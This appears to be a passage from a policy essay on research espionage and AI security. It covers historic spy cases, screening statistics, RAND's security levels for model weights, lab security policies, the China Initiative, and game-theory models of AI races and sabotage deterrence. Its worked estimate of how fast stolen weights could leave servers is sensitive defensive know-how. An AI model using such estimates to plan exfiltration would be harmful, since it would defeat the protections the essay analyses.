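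In December 1999 prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets, none of them espionage. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before the case collapsed. An FBI agent admitted that he had given false testimony about Lee's behaviour. Lee pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologized to him for the way the government had treated him. Lee had in fact copied nuclear weapons codes to an unsecured network and portable tapes, several of which investigators never found. But they had set out to solve a different offence, and nobody has shown that he gave China anything.

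Investigators misunderstood the disclosure rules in the case of Gang Chen, a professor of mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and one of the academics the FBI arrested under the Justice Department's China Initiative. In January 2021 prosecutors accused him of hiding his Chinese affiliations when he applied for a Department of Energy grant. They also pointed to millions of dollars from a university in Shenzhen, which MIT said was for a collaboration with the whole institute and not for Chen personally. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later, after Energy officials told them that the application did not require him to disclose those affiliations. Investigators might have learned this before the arrest by asking the department.

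### Screening everyone

After a scandal, a director may want to test the whole staff. Suppose a laboratory employs 10,000 people, ten of whom are foreign agents. Its test detects 90% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of other employees, which is better than most real methods can achieve.

- agents flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- innocent people flagged: 9,990 × 0.02 = about 200

So the test flags 209 people, about 4% of them agents, and misses one agent. If the laboratory had no agents, the test would still flag about 200 people. Chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 14, more than the nine that real agents add. The director therefore can't even tell from the total whether there are any agents.

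Lie detectors involve a similar trade-off. In 2003 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, used the same example of ten spies among 10,000 employees and calculated that a polygraph sensitive enough to catch eight of them would also fail almost 1,600 innocent people. If examiners set the threshold so that only about 40 innocent people failed, eight of the ten spies would pass.

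A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Running an equally accurate test on the 209 would leave about eight agents and four innocent people, so two in three of the remaining suspects would be guilty. But suppose the first test looks for relatives in China and the second for frequent travel there. Someone who visits his parents every year would fail both, so the second test would clear far fewer innocent people than this calculation suggests.

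A specific lead is usually more useful than another test. If an intercepted message shows that the agent must be one of 20 people, the original test flags the agent 90% of the time and an average of fewer than 0.5 innocent people. Anyone it flags is then about 70% likely to be the agent. The codebreakers gave MI5 such a lead on Fuchs. The approach fails if the agent isn't on the list. The test may then flag nobody, or flag an innocent person whom everyone is now inclined to think guilty. In the inquiry that led to Wen Ho Lee, investigators had drawn up their list from the wrong place.

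## Protecting research and what protection costs

A laboratory has to start protecting itself before it gets the kind of lead that exposed Fuchs. It has five main ways to do so, and each leaves some routes open to spies.

| Measure | What it mainly stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the weights by keeping them on a few closely watched machines | hackers or insiders copying the finished model | distillation through ordinary accounts, and everything researchers carry in their heads |
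| Guard the methods by telling researchers only what their own work requires | one thief or recruit giving away the whole design | leaks by senior people who know most of it |
| Vet people before hiring | some planted or already compromised staff | staff recruited later, and outside hackers |
| Restrict partners | concealed funding, and visitors with a hidden employer | the laboratory's own staff, and hackers |
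| Classify the work, so that only people with a clearance may see it | publication, casual leaks and most foreign partnerships | a spy who has a clearance, as Fuchs did |

Guarding a model's weights probably restricts science the least, because most researchers need only the model's answers. Classification restricts it the most, because it ends publication. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the US government is supposed to leave basic research open wherever it can and classify work that must stay secret. Researchers then know before they start which rules apply.

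### RAND's five security levels

Companies usually describe how well they protect model weights using a scale from RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed about thirty experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model. The scale defines each security level (SL) by the strongest attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Example of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
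| SL1 | amateurs | a second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | professionals making opportunistic attacks | weights kept only on servers, with a log of who uses them |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | few people with access, using software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | the leading state hackers in their routine operations | hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
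| SL5 | the most capable states in their top-priority operations | storage with no outside connection, and supervision of everyone who enters |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

The limit on outgoing data at SL4 works because a model's weights are far larger than its answers. Suppose the weights fill a terabyte, and one server answers 1,000 people at once, sending each 50 tokens a second at 4 bytes per token. The server needs to send only 200 kilobytes a second. If the hardware can't go any faster, a thief who takes over the server needs about 58 days to copy the weights through it. But a large company may run a thousand such servers, and a thief who controlled all of them could copy a different part of the weights from each and finish in about 83 minutes. RAND's experts argued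 heatedly about whether these limits are worth having.

They largely agreed about the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3's measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The measures for the upper levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work.

Methods are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code, chat messages and people's memories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the compute a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a method that makes training ten times as efficient equals about 27 months of ordinary progress (log₂10 × 8).

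Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five levels of protection for methods too, built mainly on compartmentalization, which means dividing the work so that few people know all of it. The first two levels are mostly good practice that many companies may already follow. The top two could require shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. The researchers expect these measures to disrupt daily work more than guarding weights does, and don't try to judge whether the protection is worth it. Researchers often make progress by hearing about a problem outside their own project, so compartmentalization also prevents some of the conversations that produce new methods.

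### Where the companies say they stand

According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, eleven companies' safety policies cover the security of model weights. Such policies mostly describe what a company plans to do once its models become more dangerous, so they are weak evidence of how the models are protected today.

Anthropic has said more about its security than most AI developers. In May 2025 it began applying stricter protections, which it calls ASL-3, to its strongest model. They included limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. In its 2026 roadmap, Anthropic says it hopes these protections keep its models "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but it does not promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It also doubts that isolated networks are feasible within the next one to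 two years. SL5 requires storing weights on such a network, so Anthropic is evidently not at SL5 and does not expect to reach it soon.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also includes recommendations for the whole industry. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that they name SL4 and cover insiders, including the chief executive. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, explains why Anthropic does not promise this itself. The company argues that some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. thezvi objects that if safety requires SL4, a company that settles for less is unsafe by its own account.

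Google's position is similar. In April 2026 it raised its standard for models that criminals or terrorists could misuse to Security Level 2+. This is RAND's SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that an earlier version reserved SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of Google's own AI research teams. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also allows the company to accept weaker security that it judges adequate, for example because similar models elsewhere have the same protection. If every company did this, each could lower its security to match the least careful one.

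*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the top level into detailed requirements. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach that level.

### The case for much tighter security

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris (2025), who run the American consultancy Gladstone AI, say they think the laboratories are dangerously exposed. They start from the possibility that American companies will soon build superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks, which might give its owner a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage. If Chinese spies can take whatever the companies discover, they argue, the United States has no lead until it secures the laboratories. Secure buildings, chips and supply chains take years to develop, so a government that waits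 until the danger is obvious will start too late.

They want background checks that cover a researcher's relatives and travel, continuous monitoring of staff and their communications, and reviews of personal phones and laptops. They argue that even loyal researchers can give way, because China's Ministry of State Security puts pressure on ethnic Chinese researchers through relatives in China, starting with the relatives' careers or health care and escalating to prison.

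Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, but they name almost none of them and redact many details. Several of their most alarming claims depend on these interviews.

| Claim | Source given |
|---|---|
| states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models | laboratory insiders |
| China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories | a former defence official |
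| unpublished Google research reached university students in China | a former senior intelligence official |
| an attack costing under $30,000 could close a $2 billion data centre for at least six months | a former special forces operator and the site's head of security |
| two flaws at OpenAI would together have let someone reach and copy valuable weights | a former OpenAI researcher |

People who know about espionage often can't give their names, so these claims could well be true. But a reader can't tell whether several people knew something first-hand or had all heard the same rumour. Harris and Harris also advise assuming that Beijing already knows every method the American laboratories use. That may be prudent planning, but they offer no public evidence that Beijing does.

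Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude had been distilled through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This is slight evidence against the claim that model weights are regularly stolen, because a Chinese company that had Claude's weights would have had little reason to open so many accounts. An intelligence service could still have copied the weights without sharing them.

The more modest claim that the laboratories could not stop a determined state has much better support. RAND reached the same view from separate interviews, and Anthropic's statements are consistent with it.

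Harris and Harris also acknowledge drawbacks to their proposals. They write that tight security slows research and that Chinese researchers have been invaluable to American technology. They consider falling behind because of heavy security just as bad as falling behind because of theft.

Congress heard a similar dispute in June 2026. In *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, Magnier (2026) reports that David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described a vast Chinese campaign that used hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and investment. John Yang, who leads a civil rights group for Asian Americans, replied that "we should use a scalpel, not a sledgehammer".

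### The China Initiative and American science

The China Initiative provides some evidence of the harm a broad campaign can do. The US Justice Department launched it in November 2018 to pursue the theft of trade secrets and technology. Its successes included the conviction of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aircraft engine technology. But prosecutors also charged academics with hiding Chinese jobs or grants, and several of these cases collapsed, including Gang Chen's.

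In December 2021 MIT Technology Review published a count of 77 cases, with about 150 defendants, under the US Justice Department's China Initiative. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted about a quarter. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. The conviction rate was low partly because many of the accused hackers were in China, where the US could not arrest them. The department ended the programme in February 2022. It said it had found no sign of bias in the prosecutions, but that the programme's name had made people think it applied a lower standard for prosecuting anyone with ties to China.

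Between December 2021 and March 2022, Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (*PNAS*, 2023). Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them.

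The survey is good evidence that fear was widespread but weak evidence of its cause. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, there was no earlier survey to compare with, and attacks on Asian Americans had increased during the pandemic. Scientists who considered leaving also did not necessarily leave. Xie and colleagues found in publication records that a growing number of Chinese-origin scientists had moved from the United States to China, but the rise began well before 2018, and Chinese universities were offering better jobs over the same period.

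In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, separately began asking universities about scientists who seemed to have undisclosed foreign ties, mostly to China. By early 2023 it had raised concerns about 246 people, 103 of whom had lost their jobs, according to the journal *Science*. Only 14 cases ended with the university finding nothing to support the NIH's concerns, but an undisclosed affiliation is not evidence of spying.

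In *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (2024), Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues estimated how the NIH investigations affected research by comparing American life scientists who had collaborators in China with those who had collaborators in other foreign countries. If the two groups' output would otherwise have followed the same trend, a gap that opens after 2018 is a sign of the investigations' effect. Scientists with Chinese collaborators fell behind, more clearly in citations than in the number of papers. The decline was steeper in fields that depended more on NIH money, which makes the investigations a more convincing cause. But it was also steeper in fields with more US–China collaboration, where the pandemic and wider political tensions would have done more damage.

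Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues found in *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024) that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to choose an American doctoral programme between 2016 and 2019. This drop came before the pandemic, but visa rules and general hostility might explain it. They also estimate that anti-Chinese sentiment lowered the output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2% to 6%.

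China's science may have suffered as well. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2023) found that Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans published lower-quality papers, on average, after the China Initiative began. An official who wants to slow China down might count that as a benefit. But Flynn and colleagues found no fall in the average number of papers by researchers in China.

Based on these studies, the campaigns probably caused a fairly small loss of output and a larger loss of trust. The studies can't show whether the campaigns were worth it, because nobody has measured how much theft the campaigns prevented.

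### China's limits on travel

China restricts its own experts more directly. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI specialists at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, published in September, reports that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval too, even for short trips. Beijing had long applied such rules to nuclear scientists, prominent academics and managers of state firms.

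Bloomberg's unnamed sources said this was not a complete ban, but they did not know whether it covered every restricted expert's family. The industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. Other outlets repeated the story without independently confirming it.

A separate, public regulation took effect on 15 September. The Standard's *China expands overseas travel curbs for top AI talent* reports that it restricts travel by people suspected of threatening China's industrial or technological security. Breaking export-control rules can be enough to trigger a restriction. Officials had become more worried after America's Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, for $2 billion. Beijing later ordered the deal undone.

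Nobody seems to have measured the effect on science yet, but a researcher who needs permission for every trip will likely go to fewer conferences and hesitate to accept a post abroad. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious engineers may leave China before they become important enough to restrict. If they do, the country could lose some of the people it most wants to keep.

The limits also resemble some of the measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list for the highest protection of methods, but an American researcher could escape a company's travel rules by resigning, whereas a Chinese researcher would still need the state's permission. The restrictions should only slightly raise an American analyst's estimate of the chance that China has a covert programme, because China would have reason to impose them simply to stop foreign companies hiring its best engineers.

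### Does secrecy protect research or provoke rivals?

People who favour openness argue that secrecy makes a rival suspect the worst, while those who favour secrecy reply that openness gives the rival the capability. American atomic research supports both arguments.

In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists tested graphite that was probably impure and got a discouraging result, and their project turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Withholding the measurement may have slowed the German project, though historians disagree about how much it mattered, because some German scientists suspected the impurities and the army thought purer graphite would be too expensive. But the wider silence on fission that followed alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov to the American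 bomb project.

Openness also had mixed results for DeepSeek. With its V3 model, it published three techniques that, according to Harris and Harris, made its use of compute more than ten times as efficient. American companies could then use them for free. But a paper about methods doesn't show how many chips a company owns, so Alexandr Wang could still claim that DeepSeek was hiding 50,000 chips.

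The choice depends on what a laboratory would disclose.

Publishing methods gives a rival the most help and the least reassurance. A university that publishes a more efficient way to train models should expect every major laboratory to try it. Publication helps a rival less if others would soon have found the method anyway, or if the rival doesn't have the chips to use it.

Sharing safety results often benefits both sides, since an accident in a rival's laboratory can harm everyone. In the early 1960s American officials spoke publicly about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt them. They could explain the idea without revealing how to build a bomb or defeat a lock. An AI laboratory can likewise publish a test for dangerous behaviour but hold back a trick that defeats a model's safeguards until developers have fixed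 the weakness. Anthropic publishes its security roadmap with some details of its defences removed, but it gives the full version to all its full-time employees, so a rival could obtain it by recruiting one of them.

Disclosing that a project exists gives away little technical knowledge and gives a rival one less reason to read meaning into silence. It could also prompt the rival to start its own project. Hiding the project may achieve little if the rival has good spies. When President Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about the bomb, and the official secrecy is unlikely to have made him more trusting.

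The case for openness is strong for most university research, because the results would be public within a year or two anyway. It is weakest for unpublished methods that would save a rival years of work.

### A university department receives an offer

Suppose a foreign institute offers a computer science department in Britain £2 million over three years for four joint AI projects. The department has never heard of the institute.

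The department first asks for the institute's legal name, its owners and the original source of the funds, and then checks the answers against company registers and publications in the institute's own language. It also consults the British government's Research Collaboration Advice Team, which advises universities on such offers. The department is looking for a concealed sponsor, especially an intelligence service or an army. Public funding is no cause for alarm, since most research institutes receive some. MI5's alert about CGTRI showed that good faith is not enough protection.

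Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 such offers come from a front for an intelligence service, and that 80% of fronts fail to explain their funding, as do 10% of honest institutes because of bureaucracy or confidentiality. Among 1,000 offers, 4 fronts and about 100 honest institutes would then give unclear answers, so an institute that gives one has roughly a 4% chance of being a front. The department has no grounds to accuse it, but should not sign until it gets a better answer.

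Next, the department sorts the projects by what the results could do.

| Proposed project | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| recognising crop disease in photographs | accept | the methods are well known and the results will be public |
| testing whether chatbots give safe medical advice | accept | both countries benefit from finding the failures |
| training one large model across many small data centres | leave out unless export-control and security advisers approve | it would make a covert training programme easier to hide |
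| hiding messages inside pictures | refuse | it is directly useful to spies |

If the institute wants only the last two, the department has learned something about the offer without having to accuse anyone.

The department then limits access by creating separate accounts and storage that contain only the material for the two accepted projects. Visiting researchers can't open other groups' unpublished work, and the system logs downloads. The same rules apply to visitors from every country, because rules based on nationality would miss a spy with a passport from a trusted country and drive away honest researchers. The contract also lets the department publish without the sponsor's approval, so the institute gains at most a few months' head start on the results.

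Before anyone signs, the department writes down what would end the project:

- it discovers that the money came from a concealed source
- the institute asks for passwords or data from outside the project
- the institute tries to bring back a topic that the department refused
- the institute tries to stop publication
- a visitor turns out to have hidden another employer

If the government issued a warning about the institute, the work would pause while the department took legal advice. Neither a spy scandal at another university nor a colleague's visits to family abroad would affect the work. If the institute's researchers couldn't get permission to travel, the meetings could move online.

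The department should also set aside enough of its own money for the project's doctoral students to finish their degrees if the partnership ends. Otherwise their supervisors will have a strong reason to overlook problems that should end it.

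## Choosing between racing, sabotage and restraint

A government that misjudges a suspected covert programme, in either direction, could lose far more than the money a university department loses by wrongly turning down a grant. A government with such a suspicion can race to build the decisive capability first, sabotage the rival's project or threaten to, or refrain from building the capability while it looks for better evidence.

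### A payoff model

In a hypothetical case, two states must each decide whether to race for a decisive capability or refrain, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows the value of each outcome to the first state on an invented scale where higher is better.

| | Rival refrains | Rival races secretly |
|---|---|---|
| First state refrains | 4 | 0 |
| First state races | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is better for a state than racing alone, because a race is expensive, tempts developers to skip safety work and leaves the winner facing a frightened rival with nuclear weapons. The worst outcome for a state is to hold back while its rival secretly races.

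Let p be the probability that the rival is racing secretly. The expected payoffs are:

- refraining: 4 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 4 − 4p
- racing: 3 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 3 − p

Refraining is better when 4 − 4p is greater than 3 − p, or when p is below 1/3. A state with these preferences doesn't need to trust its rival very much. It does better by refraining even if it thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is secretly racing.

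Suppose the state has a probability d of catching a secret racer in time to start its own race and restore the payoff of 2. Refraining against a secret racer is then worth 2d on average instead of 0, and the limit on p becomes 1/(3 − 2d).

| Chance of catching a secret racer in time (d) | Refrain if p is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 63% |
| 0.9 | 83% |

Improving detection raises the limit most when detection is already good. Going from no detection to 50% raises it by 17 percentage points, and going from 50% to 90% raises it by another 33. But detection has to come in time, because a state that finds the programme after its rival has finished still gets 0.

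### How a bad estimate starts a race

In the earlier example, an informant's single report raised the probability of a covert programme from 5% to 14%, but an analyst who counted the report three times got 59%. At 14%, refraining is worth 3.45 and racing 2.86, so the state should refrain even if it has no chance of catching a secret racer. At 59%, it should race unless its chance of catching one is at least 65%. Below that level, the analyst's counting error is enough to switch the state's best choice from restraint to racing, even though the rival's behaviour is the same in both cases.

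The mistaken belief can then become true, because the rival sees that its neighbour has started racing and races too. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. When the first state's spies eventually find the rival's programme, the analyst who miscounted will seem to have been right from the start.

A state has less reason to refrain from racing if its rival might race out of fear. Suppose p is now the probability that the rival wants to race regardless of what anyone else does, and q is the probability that a rival without that ambition races anyway because it fears the first state. The total probability of a secret race is then p + (1 − p)q. If the first state has no chance of detecting one, it should refrain only if p is below (1/3 − q)/(1 − q).

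The limit on p falls from 33% to 26% when q is 10%, to 17% when q is 20%, and to 5% when q is 30%. Once q passes one third, the state should race even if it is certain that the rival has no aggressive plans. The rival is making the same calculation, and it becomes more likely to panic if it thinks the first state is likely to panic.

### Where the model could mislead

The result depends heavily on rating mutual restraint above racing alone. Suppose a government thinks that winning would let it dictate terms to everyone, and gives racing alone a 5. Racing is then its better choice whatever the rival does, so reassurance about the rival would not persuade it to refrain. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The original table is an assurance game, in which each side would refrain if it could be sure the other would too.

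Detection can make restraint the better choice even in the prisoner's dilemma, if each side can catch the other racing. If each has a 50% chance of doing so, and a caught racer ends up in a two-sided race worth 2, refraining is again better when p is below 1/3. The state then refrains because its rival might catch it racing.

People seem to disagree about which game they are in. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises at RAND in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to a Chinese crash programme for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. Participants who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Without those procedures, there might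 be no check on whether three reports came from one source.

The zero for refraining against a secret racer may be too pessimistic. An article in Lawfare argues that nuclear arsenals might be quite resistant to interference by AGI, partly because the weapons and their delivery systems are relatively unsophisticated. If so, a state that lost the race could still deter the winner from attacking it. Giving that outcome a 1 raises the limit on p from 1/3 to 1/2, the same effect as a 50% chance of detection.

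False alarms, by contrast, lower the limit. Suppose that each one leads the state to race and the rival to follow, so that refraining beside a peaceful rival sometimes yields 2 instead of 4. With a detection probability of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%, the limit falls from 63% to 57%. A state that puts p at 59% would refrain if it ignored false alarms and race if it took them into account. With a false alarm rate of 50%, refraining would never be better than racing.

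Real governments also make many partial decisions rather than one all-or-nothing choice, do not know p or d, and depend on companies that may race without their approval. A two-state table leaves out a third country that races while the first two refrain, and an accident that hurts everyone. The thresholds therefore help show which choice each consideration favors, but officials should not treat them as instructions.

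### What formal research adds

Robert Jervis analysed much the same game in 1978 and pointed out that states are more likely to cooperate if they stand to lose less when a rival cheats, gain less by cheating themselves, or have better reason to expect cooperation. So even a government that can't do much about its rival's intentions can make cooperation more likely by making itself harder to hurt. Patching its software, for example, reduces the damage it would suffer if the rival turned out to have a secret hacking model.

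*Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, shows how a small chance of facing an aggressive state can cause an arms race that almost no one wants. In its model, two states decide whether to buy new weapons. Almost every type of state prefers that neither does, but will arm if it expects the other to. There is also a small chance that a state is the type that always arms. The most nervous of the peaceful types arm in case they face one of these. Slightly calmer types then have to worry about the nervous ones as well, so they arm too, and the same reasoning spreads to even calmer types. Under some conditions, this makes an arms race certain.

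In their model, talks can stop this process even if statements carry no penalty and states aren't bound by what they say. When states that always arm are rare enough, the model has an equilibrium with talks in which the probability of an arms race is close to zero. This is a better argument for summits than the usual one that leaders get to know each other, though it fails if states that always arm are common.

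In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), Baliga and Sjöström looked at a weak state that refuses inspections so that a stronger one can't tell whether it is armed. The doubt may provoke an attack, but it may also deter one, which gives the weak state less reason to acquire real weapons. Forcing it to accept inspections could therefore backfire, since a state that can no longer bluff may decide to arm. Saddam Hussein wanted to deter Iran by keeping it unsure whether Iraq had such weapons, but the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows the risk that this doubt will provoke an attack.

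Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro reached a more favourable conclusion about openness in *Known Unknowns* (2014), a paper on preventive war. If a state could always see a rival arming, the threat of attack would deter the rival from trying. War happens in their model because the rival might arm unseen and present the result as an accomplished fact. Fearing this, the other state may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective such attacks are, the more likely a state is to attack a rival that was not arming, because a reliable strike that demands little of the attacker can look worthwhile even on thin evidence.

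*Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first published in 2013, models a race in which information about a rival does more harm. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each chooses how much care to take, on a scale from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's system causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's care.

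For example, suppose two teams' capabilities could each be anything from 0 to 2, and each team thinks the other's success would be as bad as a disaster. If neither knows its own capability or the other's, both take full care. Reducing care from 1 to 0.9 would raise a team's chance of winning only from 50% to about 55%, which does not make up for a 10% chance that its victory ends in disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can take only as much care as the size of its lead, because otherwise the follower could overtake it by taking none. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%. Averaged over all possible leads, it is about 42%, compared with zero when neither team knows either capability.

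In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead does more to improve the odds of winning. Learning about a rival's capability lowers the risk if the two competitors turn out to be far apart, because neither then gains much by cutting corners, but raises it if they turn out to be close. In some of their cases, the risk was lower when everyone's capabilities were public than when each competitor knew only its own.

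These results about transparency differ mainly because the information is about different things.

| Work | What a state learns about its rival | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Baliga and Sjöström (2004) | whether it wants to arm | can prevent a race |
| Baliga and Sjöström (2008) | whether it is bluffing | may push a weak rival to build real weapons |
| Debs and Monteiro | whether it is arming | deters arming and prevents mistaken attacks |
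| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | how capable it is | less care |
| Emery-Xu, Park and Trager | how capable it is | more care if the gap is wide, less if it is narrow |

For AI, this suggests that states should be more willing to show each other whether a large training run is under way than how well the resulting model performs. If benchmark scores showed two countries almost level, both could take fright and hurry. But the two kinds of information are hard to separate, because an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre to check for cheating also learns roughly how strong the competitor is.

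### Racing to keep a lead

*Racing to the Precipice* also contains the best argument for racing. A developer can be careful without being overtaken only if it has a long lead. A state that believes it is more responsible than its rival might therefore try to get far enough ahead to slow down safely.

Anthropic makes a political version of this argument in an essay about 2028, which describes two possible futures. In one, democracies lead and set the rules for AI, and Anthropic says engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed under these conditions. In the other, Washington fails to close the gaps in its controls on compute, Chinese firms catch up or overtake, and authoritarian governments shape the rules. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the American lead at six to nine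 months and said that having superior cyber capabilities for that long "really matters". A country could use those months to fix its own software before a rival has a model that can find the same flaws.

Chhabra's estimate could still be right, but it comes from a company that gains if Washington restricts its Chinese competitors. Other firms have also gained from the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used it since 2017 to argue for military contracts and against regulation. It also notes that the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

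A more serious problem is that a lead makes the leader safer only if it is long enough and the rival doesn't respond by speeding up. Theft and distillation can shorten the lead, and declaring an intention to lead permanently gives the rival a reason to try both. A lead also does little for safety if the leader never uses it to slow down. Nothing in the payoff model makes a government slow down once it is ahead, and the American atomic bomb project continued after the German threat that prompted it had disappeared.

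There is also reason to doubt that China is racing to build AGI, as many Americans fear. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI to boost a wide range of industries and services, not to reach AGI (Chan 2026). CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) more cautiously describes China's approach as a messy mix in which AGI is becoming a higher priority but is not the fixed goal that it is in Silicon Valley. Both judgments concern policy and industry in general. They are good grounds for a low starting probability of a secret Chinese race to AGI, but a state that had one would presumably leave it out of its published plans.

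### Threatening to sabotage a rival

A state that can't win the race, or doesn't want to run it, could try to make sure that nobody wins. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then of Scale AI, called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If any state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. Since every state knows this, none should make the bid. (Wang had been less even-handed in January of that year, when he took out a newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "Must Win the AI War".)

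MAIM is partly a forecast. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises it as the claim that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, and so will use force to stop it. A reader can accept that forecast without accepting the accompanying recommendation that states organise their threats of force into a system. The system would include talks about red lines, a ladder of responses that starts small, agreed ways to check what a data centre is doing, and data centres built away from cities so that an attack would not kill civilians.

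The name MAIM recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after a first strike. Under MAIM, however, the sabotage comes before the rival has the weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to prevent Iran from developing nuclear arms. They therefore reject criticisms from Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney that MAIM lacks reliable retaliation and that states might not know who had attacked them. A developer can fear sabotage without knowing which rival would carry it out.

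The strongest case for MAIM starts from the claim that the danger exists with or without it. Russia would not rely on an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, and the United States would not rely on a Chinese one. Intelligence services already spy on rival states' laboratories and prepare ways to disrupt them. If a desperate state is likely to attack anyway, it seems better for everyone to know beforehand what would provoke it. On this view, threats could also give reluctant governments a reason to accept inspections.

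Suppose that in the payoff model, sabotaging a rival that is secretly racing is worth 3, the same as racing alone, and sabotaging a rival that is refraining is worth 1, because it makes an enemy of a state that posed no threat. If sabotage never led to war, the state should refrain when p is below 1/3, race when p is between 1/3 and 2/3, and attack when p is above 2/3.

But the target might retaliate. If a war between nuclear powers rates −20, a state that is certain that its rival is secretly racing should still prefer racing to sabotage unless the chance that sabotage starts a war is below about 4%. That assumes racing carries no risk of war, which Hendrycks and Khoja would dispute. If they are right that an uncontrolled race is likely to end in an attack, sabotage looks better. Much of the disagreement is about which of these risks is greater, and nobody has measured either.

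#### Can rivals see enough?

MAIM requires each state to know when its rival is close to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, thinks this is the plan's weakest point. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) describes a scenario in which China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud service and American analysts mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence. The United States sabotages the harmless project, and China retaliates. In the opposite scenario, the analysts miss a new model design and China reaches superintelligence first.

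Chips and data centres are easy to count, but better algorithms can matter as much. American officials in two administrations said DeepSeek's R1 model had surprised them. Arnold adds that progress may come faster than spies can report it, that it happens in many laboratories at once, and that each side will try to look less advanced than it is. It is also hard to tell whether a spy is monitoring a project or trying to steal it.

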